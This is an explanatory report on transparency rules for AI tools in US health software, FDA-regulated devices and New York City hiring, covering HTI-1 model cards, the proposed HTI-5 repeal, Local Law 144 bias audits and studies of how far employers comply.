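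A rule called HTI-1, which took effect in March 2024, required makers of this software to describe the predictive AI tools they supplied with it. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) counts 31 required items and calls this the first federal transparency requirement for such tools. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of the items:

- who developed the tool and who funded it
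- its intended use and out-of-scope uses
- descriptions of the training and test data
- whether it uses demographic data or information about social conditions

The full list also covers the tool's validity and fairness on test data. Developers had to supply this information in plain language by 31 December 2024 and let users open it from within the software. Doctors could read it there, but the rule did not require developers to show it to patients. The department wanted clinicians to have the same basic information about every tool so that they could judge whether it was fair, safe and suitable.

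About a year later, ONC proposed HTI-5, a rule that would remove 34 of its 60 certification criteria and revise seven. One revision would "fully remove" what ONC calls the AI model card requirements, according to its *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. ONC wants to reduce burdens and costs for software developers and health care providers. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* reports that ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI.

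The California Attorney General (2026) wrote to ONC about the proposal in February, comparing the model cards to nutrition labels. The Regulatory Review also criticised it, arguing that the government was weakening oversight when it should be strengthening it. The proposal was not yet final in late August 2026. ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* shows that this change, if adopted, will apply as soon as the final rule takes effect, whereas some of the other changes have a later date.

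The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. Its draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, includes an example model card. According to Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, the draft's recommendations for testing include measuring the rates at which a device detects disease and correctly clears healthy people, and analysing subgroups to check for bias.

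The FDA's draft guidance is labeled non-binding and "Not for Implementation". By February 2026 the FDA had put the final version on the "B-List" of its agenda, which covers documents it will issue if resources allow. Device makers seeking approval still have good reason to follow the draft, because the officials who wrote it will review their applications. Software makers had a similar reason to comply with HTI-1, because they needed certification. Since companies need approval or certification, neither regulator has to search the internet for missing disclosures.

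### What New York employers have to publish

Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use automated tools to choose among candidates for jobs or promotions in New York City. They must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that they use the tool. Cunningham and Witt (2026) describe it as still in effect in August 2026, along with a newer Illinois law that requires notice and bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment.

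The auditor compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. The main figure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool advances 300 of 1,000 applicants from group A and 210 of 1,000 from group B, B's impact ratio is 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.7. A ratio below 0.8 can attract attention under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in US employment discrimination cases. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes the 0.7 figure may keep using the tool.

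The audits cover sex, race and combinations of the two, but not age or disability. They would have exposed a problem like the one in *Gender Shades*. The auditor can calculate the ratio without knowing which applicants were suitable, so it isn't an error rate. A tool could select the same share of every group, giving each a ratio of 1, and still pick the wrong people from one of them.

Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, because small samples can distort the ratios. In a pool of 5,000 applicants, such a group would have fewer than 100 people. If a tool selected people at random with a 30% chance for everyone, a group of 100 would fall more than a fifth below that rate about one time in 13. But in a pool of a million applicants, a 2% group has 20,000 people, which is enough for a precise result. A threshold based on the number of people in a group would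 deal with the statistical problem without leaving out groups just because they are a small share of the population.

Auditors must also make many decisions themselves. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules leave open how auditors get access to the software, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the reliability of the data and the choice of groups among the problems they faced. They work for a company that developed software for these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the law but also direct experience of applying it.

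### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for material from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Most employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, where the students were studying.

| | Employers | With an audit report | With a notice to candidates |
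|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both documents.

The other 380 did not necessarily break the law. Some used no such tool. Others could send their notices by email or post, and the students, who did not submit applications, would not have seen those.

An employer could also lawfully use a tool without publishing anything. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 60% of the weight and interviews 40% has to publish an audit, but another employer using the same tool could avoid this by reversing the weights.

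Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and outsiders can't see how they weigh the scores. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", meaning that nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report is a violation.

Some employers may have hidden bad results. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues also found that one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8, although the employer may have stopped using the tool.

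An employer with a poor result had a financial reason to withhold it. At $1,500 a day, a single violation of Local Law 144 costs at most $547,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could help rejected applicants or federal regulators bring a discrimination case that costs the employer much more. Wright and colleagues point out that no federal body had offered employers protection from such cases in return for publishing. They suggest that a future law could set a minimum ratio, so that employers would have to fix a poor result as well as disclose it.

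Published audits omitted about 20% of the impact ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for indigenous people.

### The Comptroller's audit

Enforcement was weak for at least the first two years. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits, according to DLA Piper's summary, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

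The department relied on complaints to find violations, but when the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline about automated hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better routing of complaints and demonstrations of hiring tools where appropriate. It also has a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). The law firm expects more aggressive enforcement and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. The low numbers from 2023 may therefore be a poor predictor of how employers will behave when they expect enforcement. Repeating the students' search would be an inexpensive way to find out.

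Better enforcement would not solve the problem of scope. Wright and colleagues recommend that laws cover tools based on their purpose, regardless of how much weight employers claim to give them, and that employers publish their audits in one place. The EU's AI Act already lists sensitive purposes and has a central database. It lets providers argue that a system with a listed purpose is not high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a human assessment. But under the 2024 text, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, providers must document that argument and register the system, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Scoring job applicants would probably count as profiling, so a tool's maker could not avoid the high-risk rules by telling customers to give the score less weight.

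### Job seekers, clinicians and buyers as readers

The Local Law 144 audits were of little use to job seekers even when employers published them. Students who looked for them often failed to find them after clicking through an average of 17 to 19 pages. Some audits were in website footers, and others were among privacy notices and diversity statements. Only 31% of the documents that students thought might be bias audits actually were.

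Wright and colleagues judged that none of the audit reports explained enough for an applicant to decide whether to apply. The law didn't even require the reports to explain that a lower impact ratio means a larger disparity. Applicants also had nothing to compare the ratios with, because employers do not have to publish the same figures for their human recruiters. An applicant who avoided a tool with a ratio of 0.85 might instead be screened by a recruiter whose ratio was 0.6. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, an account of the study by one of the organisations behind it, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use these disclosures.

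Clinicians are better placed to use such information, since they understand the medical terms and HTI-1 put the descriptions inside software they already had open. ONC's complaint about clinical utility is still plausible, because a doctor with ten minutes for each patient has little time to read 31 items about a tool that predicts infections. But the requirement had applied to software makers for only about a year when ONC proposed to remove it. The lack of demonstrated benefit could mean that the descriptions don't help or that nobody had had time to measure whether they do.

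Counting how often doctors open the descriptions would not settle this either, because the hospital committee that chooses the software might read them once and reject a tool tested only on younger patients. That would protect the hospital's older patients even if no doctor ever clicked the link. A better study would show purchasing committees the same set of tools with and without the descriptions and compare their choices.

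Ordinary buyers may need more than the documents. DLA Piper warns employers not to assume that an audit supplied by a vendor meets the law's requirements, and recommends having lawyers review it. A restaurant with 15 staff would benefit more from a regulator that checks audits before anyone relies on them.

Disclosure rules can also change what companies do before anyone reads the results. Wright and colleagues think Local Law 144 is most likely to have an effect by making employers measure what their tools do and discuss whether they need them. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Nobody can tell whether its New York applicants are better off, because the employer does not have to publish how its recruiters treat them.
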